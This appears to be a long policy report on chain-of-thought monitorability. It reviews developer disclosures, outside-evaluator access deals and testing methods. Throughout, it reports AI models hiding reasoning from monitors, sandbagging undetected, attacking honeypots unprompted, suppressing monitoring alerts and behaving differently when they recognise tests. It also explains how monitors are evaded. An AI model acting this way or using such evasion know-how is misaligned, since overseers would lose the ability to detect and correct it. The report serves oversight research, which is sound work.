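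OpenAI also looked at what Astra does when it knows about a monitor. The researchers instructed it to attack a honeypot, a decoy service planted beside a hacking exercise. When they didn't mention monitoring, a monitor reading only the CoT caught every successful attack. When they told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning but didn't ask it to hide anything, it wrote substantially less, and the monitor caught a substantially smaller share of the attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings had no CoT at all.

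A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack, though breaking into a server is unusually incriminating. The effect of mentioning the monitor varied between tests. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Mentioning the monitor made little difference in that test, but explicitly telling Astra to evade it produced the low detection rate in the table.

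The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring sees the whole record, including the actions, but it still caught almost none of the sandbagging on those questions by either model. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A reviewer should consider this finding when reading the card's other sections, because a dangerous-capability score is weaker evidence if the developer couldn't detect a model failing on purpose.

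### How OpenAI interprets the results

Despite the overall decline, OpenAI found that Astra couldn't hide complex maths inside innocent-looking reasoning. When Astra secretly solved maths problems that required a CoT, a monitor with full access always detected it. OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely limited to harmful tasks that Astra can do without a CoT. This is reassuring about the hardest tasks, but the set of tasks that don't require a CoT has grown a lot.

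OpenAI is less sure about the cause. Controllability increased during reinforcement learning, and the increase correlated with capability without CoT. The company is "fairly confident" that it applied no significant direct grading pressure to the CoT, and quite confident that architecture changes don't explain the difference in controllability. A reader can't check either statement from the card, so a reviewer should record both as claims to test with access to the training records and design.

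The card's summary is also easy to misread. OpenAI writes that its findings are largely based on adversarial evaluations, in which it told the model to evade monitoring. This fairly describes the evasion results, but CoT monitorability also fell in the ordinary tests, where the model received no such instruction. TNW accurately reported at launch that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor when the model tried to evade oversight, but left out the decline in the ordinary tests.

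### Comparisons that fail

OpenAI's published controllability figure for GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026, is 0.3%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7%, 16.1% and 60.9% for three other models, so the four figures do not establish a two-hundredfold rise. OpenAI measured the 0.3% at a CoT length of 10,000 characters. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 2,500 tokens, twice the upper limit of the range used for the other three.

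Longer CoTs are harder to control, so GPT-5.4 Thinking might have scored well above 0.3% at the shorter length. The scores don't establish that GPT-5.5 Thinking was more controllable, because length alone could account for the difference. To make the scores comparable, OpenAI would have to run GPT-5.4 Thinking on the same tasks and report its score for CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

A comparison can also skip a model generation. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo had no access to the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, the generation between them, so readers can't tell from its figures whether the increase came with Sol or with Astra.

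Other comparisons depend on very few cases. In a test of whether models ask permission before certain actions, Astra did better than Sol on actions alone at one setting, mostly because the monitor made two mistakes about Sol. OpenAI explained this and didn't claim an improvement. It also withheld results from some kinds of test when there were fewer than three positive cases. That is sensible, but a reviewer should still list the tests whose results were withheld.

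### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish monitorability results, but they use different tests and definitions. The updated edition of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reviews all three developers' disclosures up to mid-October 2026. The table combines that paper's findings with details from the Astra card.

| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Audit mark |
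|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access and architecture | Says it would generally seek to share highly relevant architecture details | Let UK AISI and Apollo Research read Astra's CoT before release | Says it may share raw CoTs for a specific assurance purpose | Partial for all |
| Legibility | Reports evidence using its own definition | Reports evidence using its own definition | Reports scores in line with the proposed 0 to 4 scale | Partial for all |
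| Faithfulness | Scores unfaithful thinking in an automated audit of behaviour | Tests whether the CoT reveals what influenced an answer | Covers it in research papers, not systematically in safety reports | Partial for all |
| Detection | Reports monitor results on adversarial datasets and stealth tests | Reports ordinary and adversarial results | Reports results from simulated software environments and honeypots | Partial for all |
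| Monitoring uplift | Compares monitors with and without the reasoning on a stealth test | Compares CoT, actions and both | Compares CoT, actions and both | Full for all |

Davies and Bearman report that unfaithful thinking appears consistently in the automated audits in Anthropic's recent system cards, though the scores are improving in more powerful models. Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly higher CoT controllability than Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic used its most effective prompt. This change is much smaller than the one OpenAI reported for Astra, but the companies' methods differ too much to say which model controls its CoT better.

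Google published a short model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and a blog post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The detailed evidence on monitorability is in the safety report. According to Davies and Bearman, Google describes monitoring Argon as "more challenging compared to past models" but calls its CoT "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Google also found Argon's controllability no higher than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for CoT length.

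"Spontaneous" is an important qualification. After reading the 217-page report closely, the blogger thezvi concluded in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Argon can often defeat CoT monitoring when motivated to do so, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. This is consistent with a CoT that is readable by default. A reviewer should therefore record default behaviour and evasion under instruction as separate results, for Google as well as OpenAI.

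thezvi also complains that he couldn't tell what many of the scores meant, and that Google switched between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the comparison model so that Argon always won. His clearest example concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users, and not monitorability. Still, a reviewer should ask how Argon's controllability compares with that of Gemini 3.8 Flash as well. A finding of no decline needs closer checking than an admission of one, particularly when the developer picked the baseline.

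### How much the cross-developer audit establishes

Davies and Bearman rate all three companies as fully disclosing monitoring uplift and partially disclosing the other four indicators. They conclude that reporting the full set is feasible, because at least one developer has reported on each indicator. But by their own marks, no developer has yet published everything they ask for on those four, so whether full disclosure is practical remains partly untested.

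"Partial" also covers very different levels of disclosure. It can mean that a company tested only one domain, published results in a research paper instead of a system card, or released summaries instead of raw data. Google DeepMind is marked "partial" for both legibility and faithfulness, although it reports the proposed type of score for legibility and its safety reports don't systematically cover faithfulness. A government using the audit should read the notes on each company and not just count the marks.

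The full marks for uplift may be generous. Davies and Bearman ask for results across standardised threat scenarios, including one in which the CoT contains biased reasoning, but they note that the companies' tasks, conditions and metrics differ. The Anthropic comparison they cite comes from a single stealth evaluation, and they say elsewhere that reporting on a single domain or method typically earns a partial mark. Of the indicators they selected, uplift is the best disclosed but has the lowest score for external verifiability.

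OpenAI was the first to report uplift for a standard model release, in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card. All three companies now report it, which suggests that voluntary practices can spread. But they don't share a test, so a reviewer can track one company's results over time more reliably than they can rank the three companies.

### What self-reported results leave out

The developer chooses the tests from many reasonable options. It can report monitorability at a setting where its model reasons at length or at one where the model writes very little. OpenAI did both for Astra, and the decline in monitorability looked especially stark at medium effort, where Astra's CoTs were much shorter than Sol's. A less forthcoming company could have published only the results for longer CoTs without reporting any false numbers.

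Outsiders usually can't rerun the tests. Davies and Bearman found that the disclosures rely mainly on private evaluations and configurations. The monitor's instructions, the scoring code and the exact version of the model can all change a result. The developer should explain how its test monitor differs from the one it uses in production, since a strong score for the test monitor may be little evidence of how well the production monitor works.

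Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so the cards may contain nothing about models used only internally. OpenAI used Astra internally before publishing its card, and applied safeguards to that use because of the model's hacking ability. A company could use a less monitorable model for its own research indefinitely and never publish a card for it. Davies and Bearman suggest reporting every quarter or at each release, but only quarterly reporting could cover such a model, and only if the reporting duty applied to internal models.

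Developers can also optimise for published scores. A common faithfulness test rewards models for mentioning planted hints, so a company could train its models to do that without making their reasoning more faithful in general. Davies and Bearman hope that reporting several indicators will expose inconsistencies, but they leave the choice of test open, so a company could also switch to a test on which its models score better. If it does, a reviewer should ask the developer to run both the old and new tests for one release.

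The model itself could distort the results. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable in a coding test, the monitor caught less of its cheating, though Astra didn't seem able to become more monitorable than usual when asked. A misaligned model might therefore reason openly during tests and hide more of its reasoning in deployment, which would make its published score too high.

Other public documents can expose some of these gaps. In October 2026, OpenAI published a report on agents that had suppressed monitoring alerts. It printed plain-language interpretations beside excerpts from the agents' CoTs, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals, as Davies and Bearman suggest. They also cite a METR red-teaming exercise that found weaknesses in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring. A reviewer can use both documents to put specific questions to the company,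 but neither replaces a legibility score or an audit of the logs.

### Disclosing a decline and releasing the model anyway

In a 2025 position paper cited by TNW, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. OpenAI did explain why it was confident in releasing Astra, saying its alignment evaluations showed that the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions.

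Some of that evidence depends on the CoT. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by judging the CoT, so if Astra's CoT reveals less than Sol's, missed misbehaviour could explain part of the difference.

Other results rest on what the models did, so they don't have this weakness. At maximum reasoning effort on especially hard hacking exercises, Sol attacked a honeypot without being told to in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But Apollo Research cautioned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised tests and Apollo had little time. UK AISI found that Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they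 more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI has evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, but it isn't strong enough to make the loss of monitorability unimportant.

OpenAI also extended its misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. This monitoring covers actions as well as the CoT, which should help with overtly destructive acts. It is weaker against sandbagging. In OpenAI's own tests, the monitor missed nearly all sandbagging on one dataset.

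Davies and Bearman conclude from the release that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability. OpenAI faced considerable scrutiny over the disclosure, and the model still went on sale. A government that relies on publication should expect to learn about some declines without being able to stop them. It should also avoid penalising only the companies that publish bad results, since that would reward those that test less. Requiring the same tests from every developer would reduce that incentive.

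Like Pachocki, OpenAI pledges in the card not to let monitoring decline past some limit, but it adds an exception if it has new methods for showing that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. OpenAI could therefore release a less monitorable model if it judged that it had such methods. The company promised more detail on its approach "in the coming months", so a reviewer should check whether the next card gives a number for the limit and names the evidence that would justify going past it.

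## Arranging access for outside evaluators

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* points out that an evaluator needs the model's raw chain of thought to reproduce a developer's monitorability scores. Usually only the developer can supply it, so the terms of access largely determine which promises an outsider can test.

### Five levels of access

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Claims it can test | What it can't test |
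|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Answers and actions of released models | Whether the model behaves as its system card describes; how well a monitor does from actions alone | Anything about the written reasoning |
| Summarised reasoning | A rewritten version of the CoT | Whether the model appears to reason before answering, and roughly about what | Legibility and faithfulness of the original text |
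| Raw reasoning through an interface | The CoT as the model produced it, on the evaluator's own test cases | Legibility, faithfulness, detection and uplift | Unreleased models; how the developer trained the model |
| Internal models | Raw CoTs from unreleased models and, ideally, from saved copies made during training | Whether monitorability has fallen in models the public can't use, and at which stage of training | Whether the developer rewarded the CoT for its content |
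| Presence inside the company | Records, code, monitoring systems and staff | Training practice; whether the developer stores and reviews its models' reasoning | Whatever the agreement excludes |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have generally given users of their recent flagship models summaries of the reasoning, so an ordinary customer reaches only the second level. But anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek R1 can read its raw CoT. Summaries are a poor basis for a monitorability test because the model that writes them may turn garbled text into good English or leave out an incriminating line. An evaluator who scored a summary for legibility would be scoring the summarizing model's writing.

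Evaluators who can test only released models also get access late. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. An evaluator limited to public products could not have tested it during that time.

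### METR's pilot with four developers

The best precedent for the fourth level is a pilot run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw CoTs. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast the work was progressing.

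METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them highly robust. The pilot showed that four competitors were willing to let the same outside body read their models' raw reasoning, although METR wasn't checking a promise about readable reasoning.

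METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, but they received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some evaluation reports for approval.

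METR acknowledges the pilot's weaknesses. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. Companies could redact or anonymise what they had shared, and METR flagged only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It removed some interesting supporting details without flagging them. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, which makes the report less useful to rivals who want to know whether all of them are showing the same restraint.

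Google DeepMind has conditionally offered to share raw CoTs, but its Gemini 4 Argon safety report gives the purpose as "to bound latent capabilities", which means estimating the most a model could do. An evaluator who wanted to check whether the CoT was still readable and faithful would have to persuade Google DeepMind that this purpose also qualified.

### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026, the leading companies promised to go further and let outside evaluators work inside them. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety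 assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for this work on 22 September, including time to fix findings before publication.

In private, however, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports.

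Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and the same level of access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

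Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR's team in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

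This is the strongest arrangement any developer has announced for checking promises about training practice and internal monitoring. But because architecture is off limits by default, the METR team couldn't confirm a promise to avoid latent reasoning unless Anthropic made an exception. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that such an exception needs internal approval.

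### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The terms of the four agreements differ a good deal.

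| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert controls, and whether the reasoning behind this would be detectable | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints and training records | OpenAI approves in advance which staff they may talk to |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | One training run |
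| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December; raw CoTs from a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | No publishing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo Research's pilot bears most directly on monitorability. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of work, including whether relevant reasoning can be detected and whether training gives models an incentive to subvert controls. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

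Altman had promised employee-level access, but the pilots don't provide it. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI seems to be retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the pledge. It cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the weaker voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in late September.

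The limits on talking to staff matter especially for promises about training. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by Head Topics, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Engineers might mention a decision to penalise awkward-looking CoTs in a chat long before it appears in any formal document. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

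### Developers' reasons for restricting access

One worry is that a rival developer could use a large collection of raw CoTs, which show step by step how a model worked through a problem, to teach its own model the same skills. This is a good argument against publishing CoTs or selling them freely. It is a much weaker argument against giving access to a named evaluator who runs tests on the developer's own machines, where the developer can log every query and cap how much data the evaluator takes away. Davies and Bearman therefore limit their recommendation to qualified third parties, including embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers.

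CoTs can also contain dangerous material that the final answer leaves out. A model might work through part of the method for making a toxin in its reasoning, then refuse to explain it in its answer. Evaluators can screen the people who read such traces, keep the text in a secure environment, and publish scores with harmless excerpts. An evaluator testing whether a model's reasoning on coding tasks is legible may not need to see any reasoning about toxins.

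Architecture is harder to protect, because an evaluator can remember a design idea after leaving. Anthropic worries about leaks partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Its arrangement with METR separates the embedded team even from METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects. Reuters reports that companies and evaluators have also discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

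Some of these safeguards would make the evaluation worse. Engineers are less likely to speak candidly when a company observer is in the room, and long cooling-off periods would shrink an already small pool of specialists. Separating teams seems the least harmful option, though the evaluation organisation must be large enough to have more than one team.

Redaction can't fully solve the problem either, since the facts a company most wants to hide may be the ones that bear on risk. For example, whether a model passes reasoning between steps as numbers rather than text is a trade secret, but it is also central to judging if the model's chain of thought can be trusted. An evaluator might examine the design on site and publish only a verdict, but readers would then have to trust the evaluator without seeing the evidence.

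### What an access agreement should specify

A government arranging access, or recognising a private body to do it, can borrow from these deals. Seven terms matter most.

- **Covered models.** The agreement should cover every model above a stated capability level that the developer uses, whether or not it plans a release. It should identify each by version and list the reasoning settings in use.
- **Notice.** The developer should tell the evaluator when internal use begins. A duty triggered by release would have missed the six weeks or more of internal use before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.
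- **Choice of tests.** The evaluator should choose the test cases and the monitor, and be able to follow up on surprises. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will at least publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- **Compute.** A promise of "reasonable" compute could leave a test too small to be useful. Suppose an evaluator compares two models at three reasoning settings, with 400 harmful cases and 1,000 harmless ones for each. That makes 2 × 3 × 1,400 = 8,400 runs before anyone repeats a test. The agreement should state a minimum.
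- **Publication.** The evaluator should be free to publish adverse findings by a fixed date, with a short delay only if the developer needs to fix a dangerous flaw. The right should cover internal models too.
- **Redaction.** The parties should agree on narrow categories beforehand. Anthropic lets METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Apollo's terms rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. A government should receive the unredacted report.
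- **Payment.** The evaluator's income shouldn't depend on the developer's approval. Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its compute. METR also takes no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research* page, but companies have given it access and tokens.

The terms on publication need the most careful drafting. If Transluce found that an internal-only model's reasoning had become unreadable, it could report this to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public. Apollo's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. This restriction protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake, but it might also keep an accurate account of undocumented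 training decisions from ever reaching the public.

Funding is also difficult. Charitable money keeps evaluators independent of developers, but it may not support permanent teams at every large company. A government could pay evaluators directly, or it could collect a fee from all covered developers and distribute the money without letting them choose who receives it. Either would be better than having each company hire its own examiner.

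### How access can fail

**The evaluator may be testing the wrong model.** *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) includes a company lying about which model it is running among the threats to governing AI in use. An honest mistake could do the same damage, for example if the evaluator's interface used a higher reasoning setting than the product. For a released model, the evaluator can secretly run the same prompts through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers. If they differ much more than answers from repeated runs of one version do, something is wrong. For an internal model, an embedded evaluator could compare cryptographic hashes of the weights of the model being tested and the copy employees use. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it would almost certainly change if the weights changed even slightly. The evaluator would also have to compare the instructions and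 settings, which the hash doesn't cover.

These checks work best when the developer basically cooperates. Ansari finds that most tools for overseeing deployed models already have a commercial basis, but rates none as adequate against a highly capable state-level operator.

**The developer may select the CoTs.** An evaluator who draws 300 CoTs at random from a complete log has a good chance of finding even fairly rare problems. If 1% of the CoTs were unreadable, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the developer picked the 300, finding no unreadable ones would be almost no evidence about the rest. Warning signs of selection include gaps in the numbering, a log much smaller than recorded usage, and a sample with suspiciously few errors or monitor alerts. The evaluator should receive an index of all the CoTs and draw the sample from it, even if some entries need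 redacting.

**Evaluators may depend on the developer's goodwill.** METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies shaped its pilot, including the option to leave silently and its relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and it has published criticism of companies that gave it access. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) used non-public material from Anthropic and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

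Subtler influence is harder to detect. RBC-Ukraine, relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack, though the researchers said the main conclusions were unchanged. An outsider would need the earlier draft to judge the changes. A regulator should keep every draft, along with the developer's requests for changes. It should also publish the list of participating companies before testing starts, so that everyone can see if one drops out. Other signs that an evaluator depends on a company would be that it criticizes the company only vaguely when its access is about to be renewed, or that it never contests a redaction.

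**There may be too few qualified people.** Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, with six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

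The six-person team at Anthropic is an improvement, but it is small for such a large developer. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. He works for a security vendor, but he makes a fair point about Anthropic's own comparison with bank examiners, who work in larger teams and follow long-established procedures. Placing six people at each of five developers would take 30 specialists, before allowing for cool-off periods.

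If an outside evaluator had too few staff, its reports would be late, leave many systems unexamined and rely heavily on AI summaries. Readers could miss the shortage if the evaluator published only its findings, so each report should state how many days people worked on it, what share of the sampled traces a person read, and which parts of the developer's records nobody opened.

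## Testing how well a model's reasoning can be monitored

An evaluator with access to raw CoTs can test their legibility, faithfulness and controllability, then measure how well a monitor detects harmful behaviour and how much of that detection depends on the CoT. It makes sense to run the tests in roughly that order because the early ones take few resources and help explain a bad result later. For example, if a monitor misses half of a model's harmful acts, the legibility results can help show whether the CoT was too hard to follow.

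### Legibility and coverage

The most practical legibility test comes from Google DeepMind and uses a 0 to 4 scale like the one Davies and Bearman propose. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A language model, the "autorater", scores each CoT for legibility and for coverage, which is whether the CoT contains every step the person asking the question would need to reach the same answer.

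| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gibberish, or a different language from the question | None of the necessary steps |
| 1 | Small pieces make sense | A few relevant steps |
| 2 | Some parts make sense and others don't | Some steps, with several important ones missing |
| 3 | Clear apart from occasional phrases | Most of the steps |
| 4 | Easy to follow throughout, in the language of the question | Every necessary step |

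The two scores can differ widely. Suppose someone asks in English for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A complete derivation in German scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. An English CoT that shows only the square root of 25 being taken scores 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it omits how the 25 was calculated.

The evaluator scores CoTs only on hard questions that the model answered correctly. On an easy question the model may not need its CoT, and on a wrong answer a muddled CoT may only show that the model could not solve the problem. The evaluator should also test the autorater by damaging some good CoTs, for instance by deleting a key step, and checking that their scores fall.

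Emmons and colleagues tested five models from 2025, and all scored at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage. When the researchers switched to a weaker autorater, Qwen3 235B's legibility score dropped from 97.3% to 93.6%. They consider the two autoraters' results similar, but that drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst models under the first autorater. An evaluator comparing two versions of a model should therefore use the same autorater for both.

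A high score means a person can follow what the model writes by default on hard problems. The CoT could still misstate why the model chose its answer, and the test doesn't cover a model that is trying to hide something. The autorater may also fill in a missing step without noticing, since its own ability affects which steps it treats as obvious. Questions that were hard in 2025 also get easier as models improve. Once a model can answer them without writing any reasoning, the test only measures how well it explains itself, so evaluators need to keep finding harder questions.

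### Faithfulness

The usual faithfulness test adds a cue to the prompt, as Anthropic's researchers did with their hints. The evaluator asks each question many times, with and without a cue such as "an expert thinks the answer is C", and scores the CoTs only on questions where the cue changes the model's answers.

The model might have picked C even without the note, which complicates the test. Suppose it answers C in 20% of runs without the note and 50% with it. The note must have caused at least 60% of the C answers in the runs that included it, but nobody can tell which ones. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines an outcome as caused by the cue (here, the note) if it occurs with the cue and would not have occurred without it. No single run can show both, so the evaluator can score a set of runs but can't prove that a particular CoT left out the real cause of the answer. The definition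 also excludes cases where the cue changed the reasoning but not the answer.

Perturbation tests alter the CoT itself and let the model finish from there. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early study of Claude models that used three kinds of alteration:

- **Cutting the CoT short.** If the model gives the same answer after losing most of its reasoning, the missing part probably had little effect.
- **Inserting a mistake.** If the answer doesn't change, the model may not have been relying on that step. It may also have noticed the mistake and corrected for it.
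- **Paraphrasing.** The evaluator keeps the meaning but changes the words. If the model then does much worse, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader couldn't see. If it does equally well, it probably wasn't using a code that depends on exact wording.

These tests need more access than cue tests because the evaluator has to edit the CoT and make the model continue from the edited version.

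The choice of task can determine a test's result. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time, which cost about $1 to $2 per model and task. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences proved necessary, and the paper calls this reasoning "decorative". But the tasks were judging the sentiment of short texts and solving school maths problems, which these models can probably do without writing out their reasoning, so the result is poor evidence about how they use a CoT on hard problems.

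*Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes a test in which the evaluator changes the factor that the CoT described as decisive. If a model rejects a loan application and writes that the income is too low, the evaluator raises the income and checks whether the decision changes. Evaluators can also remove knowledge from the model itself and check whether its answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that faithfulness measured by changing the text and faithfulness measured by changing the model are related but asymmetric. It also warns that the "ground truth" researchers use to validate these tests holds only for particular tasks.

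Passing one faithfulness test is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass another. Failing one is more informative because it shows at least one way the CoT can mislead, though a cue can also shape the written steps without the model mentioning it.

### Controllability

Controllability tests attach an instruction about the CoT to an ordinary question, as OpenAI's did for Astra. Yueh-Han and colleagues developed a widely cited version, CoT-Control, in March 2026. They wanted to know whether models could deliberately mislead a monitor, but that is hard to measure directly, so they tested whether models followed harmless instructions instead. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) describes three categories of instruction in CoT-Control: leaving something out (e.g. a given word), adding something (e.g. a marker before each sentence) and changing the style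 (e.g. writing in capitals). Models could readily follow such instructions in their final answers but mostly failed to follow them in their CoTs, although larger models did better.

That was reassuring at the time, but some newer models are more controllable. OpenAI measured 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra in its own tests. Van Deventer and colleagues measured average compliance of 50% for another developer's model, GLM-5.2, compared with about 8% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for OLMo-3.1-32B.

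An overall score can mislead, however. Across twelve models, Van Deventer and colleagues found that scores on the adding and style tasks tended to rise together, with an average correlation of 0.61, as did scores on the two leaving-out tasks, at 0.74. But the average correlation between the two groups was −0.29, so a model that was good at writing in capitals was, if anything, slightly worse at leaving things out. Models that were good at leaving things out often scored lower on monitorability, while those that were good at adding or restyling more consistently scored higher.

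This makes sense, since a model hiding a plan from a monitor has to leave it out of its reasoning. Van Deventer and colleagues reasonably recommend reporting the categories separately. Their evidence is thin, though, because it covers twelve models and only two tasks that require leaving something out. A study they cite, by Haskins and colleagues, also doesn't quite fit the division. It found that a model's ability to change letter case did not predict whether it would later obscure its reasoning, but its ability to add a prefix to each sentence did.

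A high controllability score means that the model could probably reshape its reasoning if it had a motive to, not that it ever does. A low score doesn't rule out concealment, because a model that is bad at following arbitrary formatting rules might still be able to omit one incriminating thought, or it might have failed the test on purpose.

### Detecting harmful behaviour

Detection tests measure what overseers most want to know. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI set out a framework for them in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), and several later papers have adopted its metric. Their suite contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three kinds:

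- **Intervention.** The evaluator changes something in the model's environment, such as adding a hint, and asks the monitor whether the change affected the model's behaviour.
- **Process.** The evaluator chooses a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of two theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to work out which one the model used.
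- **Outcome-property.** The evaluator can establish some property of the output independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding test. The monitor has to predict it.

Only some of these evaluations involve harm. A monitor that can tell which theorem a model used is reading the CoT well, but it might still miss sabotage.

The suite scores a monitor on both its hits and its false alarms. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula:

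g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

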